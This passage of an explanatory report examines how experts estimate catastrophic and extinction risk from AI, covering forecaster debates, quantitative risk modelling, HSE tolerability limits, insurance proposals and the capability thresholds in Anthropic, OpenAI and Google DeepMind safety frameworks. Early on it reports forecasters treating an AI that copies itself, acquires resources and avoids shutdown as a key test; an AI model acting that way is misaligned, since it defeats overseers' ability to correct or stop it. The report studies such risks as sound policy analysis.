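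It then organised a longer debate in 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. During the debate, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

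The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to severe harm from AI, which included very low wellbeing and large falls in population as well as extinction.

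Ignorance of the other side's case therefore doesn't explain the disagreement among these 22 people well. Much of it seems to come from broader expectations about how quickly technology can transform the world and how well societies adapt, and a few years of evidence wouldn't overturn those expectations. The Institute picked the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% is probably wider than a random sample of experts would produce. The debate also predates most of the evidence now available about AI agents.

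The stalemate also doesn't show that the truth lies in the middle, and where the middle is depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by large multiples, is about 1.5%.

### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They examined the methods that forecasters could use and concluded that nobody has a sound way to arrive at a number, though they don't claim that the risk is zero.

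An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of millions of other drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class because no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Analysts have to choose other cases for comparison, and their choice can lead to almost any estimate. Species that met a more capable competitor often died out, which suggests a high risk, but most technologies that people feared turned out to be survivable, which suggests a low one.

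A tested model can sometimes take the place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid without having watched one destroy a city, because they can measure its orbit and have checked the physics on many other objects. Nobody has a comparable theory linking what an AI system can do to human extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, made the related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey named no mechanism by which extinction would happen.

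Without records or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good judgement about very rare events. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Suppose an event really has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%. Her expected penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, higher than if she had said 0.1%. Ordinary errors on other questions would far outweigh that difference, so she could overstate rare dangers tenfold for years and still have an excellent record. AI experts have no track record at all on predicting human-level AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

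Agreement between estimates doesn't make up for this. When researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, the answers clustered near 10%. The published surveys had probably influenced those answers, and they may have influenced some human experts' estimates too.

AI Impacts has defended its method. In 2023 it used four versions of the question, one of them limited to the next 100 years, and its *FAQ* reports that three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one odd phrasing, though researchers could still give the same mistaken answer to four similar questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues more modestly in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The survey is much better evidence of what researchers think than of how large the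 risk is.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a policy would cost C and would remove a fraction r of the chance p of a catastrophe that would cause a loss L. On expected harm alone, the policy is worth having if p is greater than C ÷ (r × L). If the loss is 1,000 units and the policy costs one unit and halves the risk, it is worth having when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the policy because the odds are unknowable is acting as though the chance were below 0.2%.

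By the same calculation, whether the dispute over p matters depends on how much the policy costs. At a break-even point of 0.2%, the concerned group from the 2023 debate would adopt the policy, but the sceptics, who put p at 0.12%, would not. If the policy cost a tenth as much, the break-even point would fall to 0.02% and both groups would support it. Unreliable probabilities therefore do little to weaken the case for cheap precautions, such as reporting serious incidents, but they do much more to weaken the case for expensive ones, such as a long halt in development.

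The reply assumes that AI development continues unless someone shows a danger. If developers had to prove safety first, the lack of an estimate would stop them. The reply also requires a guess at r, the share of the risk that the policy removes, which may be as hard to estimate as p. Bloomberg's journalists took a middle position in an article that Insider.gr published in Greek as *Bloomberg*. They conceded that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but treated the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best attempt they knew of at an answer. That is a reasonable way to use the surveys, as long as nobody mistakes the estimates for measurements.

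### Hubinger, Khlaaf and LeCun

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's figure correctly, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which cuts the period from ten years to about four. Hubinger's estimate is stronger than the AI Impacts median because it covers only extinction and has a deadline.

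Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. She warns that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. Engineers can test whether a model misreads a reactor's sensors, but they have no similar test for human extinction. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports Khlaaf's comments from an article in WIRED.

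Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. In remarks that TVW quotes without a date, he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. He gives no probability for this, so Khlaaf's demand for quantifiable evidence applies to him too.

LeCun is known as a sceptic, but other experts share his concern about concentrated power. MIT's panel ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and put its chance of becoming catastrophic above 10% even with practical, cost-effective precautions. Yoshua Bengio, who is far more worried than LeCun about losing control of AI, also warns about concentrated power, according to Mediafax. Bengio wants to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but some critics of extinction warnings fear that the resulting rules would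 favour the technology giants over smaller competitors.

### Which disagreements could common criteria settle?

Common criteria could remove most of the confusion over definitions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, don't all mean the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the collapse of civilisation from biological extinction. People live all over the world, and some could survive the loss of modern institutions, so extinction would require a further mechanism. An assessor could ask for separate estimates of extinction, permanent disempowerment, a million deaths and concentrated control of information. Hubinger and LeCun would still rank these harms differently, but readers could see where they disagree.

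A shared format could also set the time period and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over time, Williams's figure is a 33% chance each year, while 10% over a decade is about 1% a year. This is only a rough guide, since the risk may well grow as AI improves. Irving's 50% can't be compared with either figure because it has no period.

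Factual disagreements are harder to resolve. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave estimates for 2100 that were five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so the estimates depend heavily on how fast AI advances, which forecasters also disagree about. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Criteria can't determine who is right, but people can use them to commit in advance to the evidence that would change their assessment. The 2023 debate suggests that even well-chosen evidence may not change it much.

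Even if experts agreed on the probability of disaster, they would still disagree about values. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So 63% chose the current pace or a faster one, although 51% of respondents to the extinction questions gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. Unless the two groups of respondents differed greatly, at least 14% held both views. They may think that AI's benefits justify the risk, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it. MIT, by contrast, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action to reduce it.

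## What would a shared set of risk criteria contain?

Experts who agree on what counts as a catastrophe may still have no way to judge a particular AI system. They would also need a list of harms, a risk model for each harm, measurable indicators, a severity scale, a likelihood with its uncertainty, a limit, a test of safeguards, and rules about evidence, judges and breaches. Most of these criteria, and most of the gaps in them, concern measurement.

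*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes those gaps in detail. SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit that promotes better AI risk management, published it in September 2026 with researchers from several other institutions. It draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper compares two methods for estimating AI risk. Both methods' lead authors helped write it, so the agreement it reports is probably strongest among people who already think risk models are worth building, and even they left most of the design questions open.

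### Harms, risk models and indicators

Lists of harms are easy to find, but nobody has a rule for deciding when one is complete enough. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, contains a large number of risks, many of which overlap. The workshop covered only cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and some forms of losing control of AI.

Each harm can come about in more ways than modellers have time to study, so Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds. If assessors model nine kinds of cyberattack and expect $40 million of damage a year, the true total could be $45 million or $400 million, depending on the attacks they left out. The $40 million figure could still help a company choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that a system's total risk is below a limit. Cybersecurity is in the best position because MITRE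 ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lets modellers divide an attack into standard steps. Nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

A risk model traces the path from a hazard to a harm. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals have to get into a company's network, avoid detection, and lock its files before they can demand payment. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) quantify the risk from such a sequence by multiplying how often somebody starts it, the chance that every step succeeds, and the harm if they all do.

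Experts mostly agree on tracing a path like this. The workshop also expected the field to need several models of each risk, as in climate science, because an answer deserves more trust when models with different assumptions give similar results. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but still rank the same safeguard first, which is often all a company needs to know.

Experts don't agree on how to diagram the path to harm. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, an event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes, and a Bayesian network shows how the probability of each event depends on the others. Two teams that model the same attack in different formats may struggle to compare their results.

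Risk estimates also depend on how the steps are linked. Suppose an attack has two steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack works 25% of the time, but if the same skill gets an attacker through both, the figure is closer to 50%. AI abilities tend to rise together, since a system that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, partly because estimating the links takes so much work. Each pair of parameters needs its own estimate, and going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Workshop participants therefore doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate with so little data.

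An indicator is a measurement that feeds into the risk model, such as a test score. Workshop participants broadly agreed that general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can show that an AI system has an ability but not how often people would use it to cause harm. They wanted tests built around specific scenarios, and a common format for reporting results. Modellers can also use records of past incidents and expert judgement, but nobody has a principled way to combine these with test results. One difficulty is that incident records rarely show whether an attacker used AI.

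The baseline, meaning the harm people would do without AI, is also getting harder to observe as criminals adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers may eventually have to rely on uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### Severity and likelihood

Deaths, injuries and money are the obvious units for a severity scale. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators and companies may want to begin with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as deaths. But there is no agreed way to weigh one kind of harm against another. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has faced the same problem for decades. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) concedes that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child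 with that of an elderly person, or death from a dreaded cause such as cancer with other deaths.

Any scale that covers both lives and money implies an exchange rate between them. California's AI law puts more than 50 deaths and more than $1 billion of damage in the same catastrophic category. If the two thresholds are treated as equivalent, the implied rate is $20 million per death.

Governments can avoid assigning an exact value to each harm by using bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact bands. Someone still has to decide how much damage to privacy or democracy belongs in the same impact band as a thousand deaths.

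The workshop favoured estimating likelihood through structured questioning of experts, with the uncertainty stated openly. In Murray and colleagues' method, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges many times and records the resulting harm each time. From the spread of outcomes, an assessor can make a claim such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

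Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this on nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Those nine worked on only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them. One expert estimated a risk factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

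To cover the other attacks, the researchers prompted an AI model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They could compare these simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply through the model, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some places. Jackson and colleagues also see this shortcut as circular, because assessors would be using AI to judge the danger of AI.

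By the nine models' estimates, the best AI systems of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. However, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the tenfold gap shows why. If one method gives $20 million a year and another gives $200 million, it's unclear whether the risk exceeds a limit of $50 million. The method also probably underestimates the total when most of it comes from rare, enormous losses, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of possible attacks.

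Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records, but AI has caused none of the catastrophes that AI risk models describe. Assessors can't show that a risk model is valid without such outcomes, which the model is meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing one step of the model in an uplift study or varying the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. The workshop did not settle how much checking would be enough.

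### Two kinds of limit

The simplest limit caps expected harm. If an activity can lead to several outcomes, each with a likelihood *p* per year and a severity *s*, then

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

and the activity passes if the sum is below the cap.

A frequency-severity limit allows larger accidents only at lower frequency. Regulators often draw it as a line on a chart called an FN-curve. One common form is

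*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*ᵃ

where *F*(*N*) is how often per year an accident kills *N* or more people, *C* sets how strict the limit is overall, and *a* sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises.

These limits can rank the same risks in opposite orders. Of the two invented plants from the start, one has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing ten people and the other has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of killing ten thousand, so both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. If a regulator sets *C* at 0.1 and *a* at 2, accidents that kill ten people may happen at most once in 1,000 years, and the first plant just passes. Accidents that kill ten thousand may happen at most once in a billion years, so the second plant exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000.

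If the second plant's owners made its accident ten times rarer, the plant would have a tenth of the first plant's expected deaths and would still fail the criterion. Expected harm stays the same when an accident is ten times larger but ten times rarer, but when *a* is above 1 the regulator requires the larger accident to be rarer than that. A regulator may want this because one accident that kills ten thousand people can overwhelm hospitals and governments, while a thousand smaller accidents spread over centuries would not.

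The two limits can give different results even when *a* is 1. A plant with several possible kinds of accident may stay just under the line at every accident size, yet have more expected deaths than a plant with a single possible kind of accident just over the line.

### How HSE decides what is tolerable

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It would rule out an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. People may accept a tolerable risk for its benefits, as long as the operator makes it as low as reasonably practicable. This usually means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. HSE would not usually ask for more work to reduce a broadly acceptable risk.

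HSE considers an annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. For both groups, it considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. It also considers a single accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

The limit for large accidents came from politics as much as from science. Officials had studied the danger to people living near the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE calls all these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and the 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. HSE also admits that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, a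 British construction worker's yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438, about one-twentieth of the limit.

The 50-death limit would work badly if extended to human extinction, the worst fear about AI. If *a* is 1, an event that killed eight billion people would be allowed no more than once in 800 billion years. No assessor could demonstrate that, so a limit on extinction would have to apply to something else, such as the abilities or safeguards that matter most in the risk model.

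Older industries operate without a single limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Governments could agree on the units and form of an AI limit but choose different numbers. AI does not yet have shared units, because many of its thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues consider too vague to enforce consistently.

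The numbers also mean little unless the criteria state which harms and what period they cover. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company could divide its risks into as many categories as it liked, it could stay under every limit and still create a large total risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit business planning but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

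### Safeguards and residual risk: an invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Without AI, attackers make 100 attempts a year to break into companies' networks, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is therefore 100 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100 million a year. Under the criterion, a new AI system may add at most $50 million a year in expected harm after safeguards. The developer's safeguards remove 80% of the harm the system would otherwise add.

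| | AI raises the success rate to 5% | AI raises the success rate to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with AI | $250 million | $400 million |
| Added harm before safeguards | $150 million | $300 million |
| Added harm after safeguards | $30 million | $60 million |
| Verdict | Passes | Fails |

The verdict changes at a 7% success rate, so two assessors who agree on the harm, the limit and the safeguards can still reach opposite verdicts if one expects 5% and the other 8%. If the true rate is 5%, the rate measured in a trial of 100 attempted attacks would typically differ from it by about two percentage points through chance alone, so even a careful test might not settle the disagreement.

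A criterion also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. If the assessors consider 5% and 8% equally likely, the average residual harm is $45 million and the system passes, even though there is an even chance that its true harm is over the limit. The system would fail a stricter rule that required 95% of the plausible range to be under $50 million. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a limit may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for ranking safeguards.

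The 80% is also an estimate. At a 5% success rate, the safeguards need to remove about 67% of the added harm, and at 8% they need to remove about 83%. Most risk models describe attackers and defenders at one moment, but attackers change their methods, so a safeguard that stops 80% of the harm in January may stop much less by June. Experts accept that a safety case can use a risk model as evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. But they haven't yet agreed on how to measure the reduction in harm, so developers can't show that their safeguards are enough.

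AI could also increase the number of attacks. If the success rate is 5% but attackers make 200 attempts, the residual harm is $80 million and the system fails. This concern is realistic because Murray and colleagues found that AI affected the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage across the nine cyber models, with no single factor dominating.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Suppose rival AI systems have already raised the success rate to 4.5%. Against that baseline, a new system that raises the rate to 5% adds only $25 million and passes without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues worry about a related problem, in which each company takes more risk because it expects its competitors to do the same. Shared criteria would have to specify one baseline for everyone.

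### Evidence, judges and breaches

Workshop participants agreed more on evidence than on who should judge it. They supported publishing a risk model's general findings but giving the details only to trusted technical bodies, because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. They also wanted modellers to record every assumption and to revise the model whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, not only on a fixed schedule. Some proposed legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a remedy, since they might otherwise keep quiet.

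It seems clear that the judges of a developer's risks shouldn't include an auditor that has previously sold it services. Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should check them with independent information. Others suggested an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would compare many independent risk models. But they noted that the panel works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies would have similar reasons to press for low estimates, and nobody at the workshop had a full solution to this problem.

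The rules also have to specify what happens after a breach. Jackson and colleagues mention deployment pauses and mandatory audits as possible responses. Koessler and colleagues describe a wider range, which includes telling the company's board or a regulator, having outsiders run extra tests, and giving the regulator a veto. Without a rule, a developer whose residual harm came out at $60 million could add safeguards, argue that the success rate is really 5%, or release the system anyway.

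### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could avoid most of these calculations by setting a threshold for what its models can do without extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues treat a model's abilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk. Abilities are much easier to test than risk, but a threshold based on them leaves out how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

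A risk threshold addresses the harm itself and can measure different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology might unknowingly accept far more expected deaths from one than from the other. Setting a risk threshold before testing also makes it harder for a company to accept the results, whatever they are. A risk threshold leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

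The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. A company can exploit that uncertainty to produce the low figure it wants and make it look scientific. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single person controls the overall estimate. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be. Companies already make those decisions implicitly whenever they release a model, so refusing to set a threshold only hides them.

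Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. In the invented example, each percentage point added to the success rate means one more successful attack, costing $50 million. A system without safeguards therefore reaches the limit when the success rate rises from 2% to 3%. The developer would find the test score that corresponds to a 3% success rate and require safeguards for any model that scores higher. It could then make most decisions from test results and return to the risk estimate only when it revised the threshold.

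This is a sensible compromise while estimates can differ tenfold, but it has two weaknesses. The link between the test score and the success rate still depends on expert judgement, so the developer may have a precise test for the wrong level of ability. Koessler and colleagues also say that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions rather than determine them. That gives a company room to explain away a bad result, which a threshold should prevent. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

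### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard University, proposes with Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit an AI version of the yearly "data call" used in the US terrorism insurance programme. The US government created the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it shares extreme terrorism losses with private insurers.

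Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate the total loss and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash coordinates, the types of building affected, and how long the cloud service stays down. The estimated loss from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was more than $240 billion.

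Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers to take part in the exercise, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would be useful even if the estimates were poor, because officials would think through disasters in advance and might spot precautions to take now.

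The proposal would help estimate severity but not likelihood, because the Treasury asks insurers only what the attack would cost. If the $240 billion attack had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected annual harm would be $240 million, but at 1 in 100,000 it would be $2.4 million. An insurer needs to know both severity and likelihood to price a risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help most with frequent, modest losses and least with unprecedented disasters.

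Carpenter and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to worry that an AI catastrophe, unlike an attack on a few buildings, could be global and set off further disasters. But they reply that insurers already have to think about similar events that don't involve AI, such as a massive cyberattack, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. They also claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. That is doubtful as long as officials choose the scenario and nobody has to estimate its likelihood. A precise figure of $240 billion could just as easily make a remote danger look more real.

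AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a return for covering the losses from a disaster. Developers whose safety practices were rated worse by a standard, independent Catastrophic Risk Index would pay more. The index's compilers would first need agreed criteria for comparing developers, so the bonds couldn't replace shared criteria.

### Slow and diffuse harms

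Nearly all these methods assume an event that can be counted and traced to a cause. But power can become concentrated and trust can erode over years, through millions of small decisions, with no single accident to put in a risk model. It would be hard to work out how much one company's AI system had reduced trust, or to insure against that loss. If the criteria covered only countable harms, people might come to treat the others as acceptable.

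Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and biased algorithms out of their paper, though they think some of its questions may also apply to those harms. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold that covers only direct effects, which would exclude harm to workers displaced by AI.

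Risk criteria may not always need numbers. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* allows assessors to express likelihood in words such as "negligible" or "significant". The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes HSE's three regions as applying to both quantifiable and unquantifiable risks.

HSE has also acted on risks that were low on average. In the late 1990s, the British public's average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in greater danger. But criteria stated in words leave a lot of room for disagreement. One assessor could call a loss of trust tolerable and another unacceptable, and no measurement would show who was right.

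Koessler and colleagues instead propose developing measurements for discrimination, disinformation and social disruption before setting limits on them. For concentrated power, an assessor might track what share of a country's people get most of their news through one company's AI. That would at least show a trend, and a government could limit the share. A company could stay under that limit and still gain power in other ways, so the measure would need regular revision.

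Governments can also forbid some acts without estimating their expected harm, as they did with chemical and biological weapons. To limit concentrated power, for example, a law could forbid any government from putting its police under an AI system that answers to one person. Loss of trust is harder to handle this way, because most of it would come from acts nobody would want to ban.

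## Which criteria are in use now, and where do they differ?

AI developers already decide whether their models are safe enough to release by criteria they wrote themselves. Their frontier safety frameworks name similar dangers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their own levels of danger, and a level in one framework rarely has an exact match in another.

### From a threat to a decision

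Anthropic, for example, starts from the threat that somebody could use its Claude models to make a biological weapon, and sets capability thresholds for that threat. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

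To evaluate Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, Anthropic had people use it for scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that task, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it.

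A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They consider test results, but no score automatically determines the decision. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

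### What twelve companies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards against misuse, some form of oversight, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

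The companies mostly worry about the same three dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, which could make the others arrive sooner. Meta and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, leave out AI research automation. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA adds unlawful discrimination on a large scale. None of the twelve companies has a category for job losses or concentrated power, although MIT's panel ranked the centralisation of power among the most severe risks.

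The companies differ more on how to recognise a danger. xAI and Magic, a small developer of coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft prefers thresholds described in words because it thinks the science is too young to support firmer ones.

### Three dangers on three scales

The table is based on Anthropic's wording from 2026 and on the wording in force in December 2025 for OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, version 2) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0). Most entries are paraphrases.

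| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Levels assigned in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. CB-2: replaces rare experts in developing a novel one | High: helps a "novice" create a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human help | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 |
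| Cyberattack | Tier 2: runs whole operations autonomously, develops novel attacks and adapts to keep its access | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra at Critical. Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2 |
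| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles largely because of AI | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Speeds up progress substantially over past rates, or fully automates a research team's work at similar cost | Anthropic: threshold met on expectations, but not by Mythos 5.2 |

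The lower biological levels at OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly comparable. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background, so OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe similar people making similar weapons. The labels can still mislead, because Microsoft calls someone with that kind of education "medium-skilled" rather than a novice.

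The companies also use different baselines to measure how much help a model adds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Since those models could already help a little, a new model adds slightly less against Anthropic's baseline than against the other two.

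The upper biological levels don't match. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known, regulated pathogen without any human help. The model would be Critical under OpenAI's wording, but this alone wouldn't put it at CB-2, because the pathogen isn't new. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, since it refers to expected harm, but readers can't compare it with the others without knowing how much harm counts as severe.

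The cyber levels are even harder to compare. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and two months later Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2. Astra may be better at hacking, but the two levels have different requirements. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Tier 2 also requires it to run the whole operation and keep its access, so one model could be Critical at OpenAI and below Tier 2 at Anthropic.

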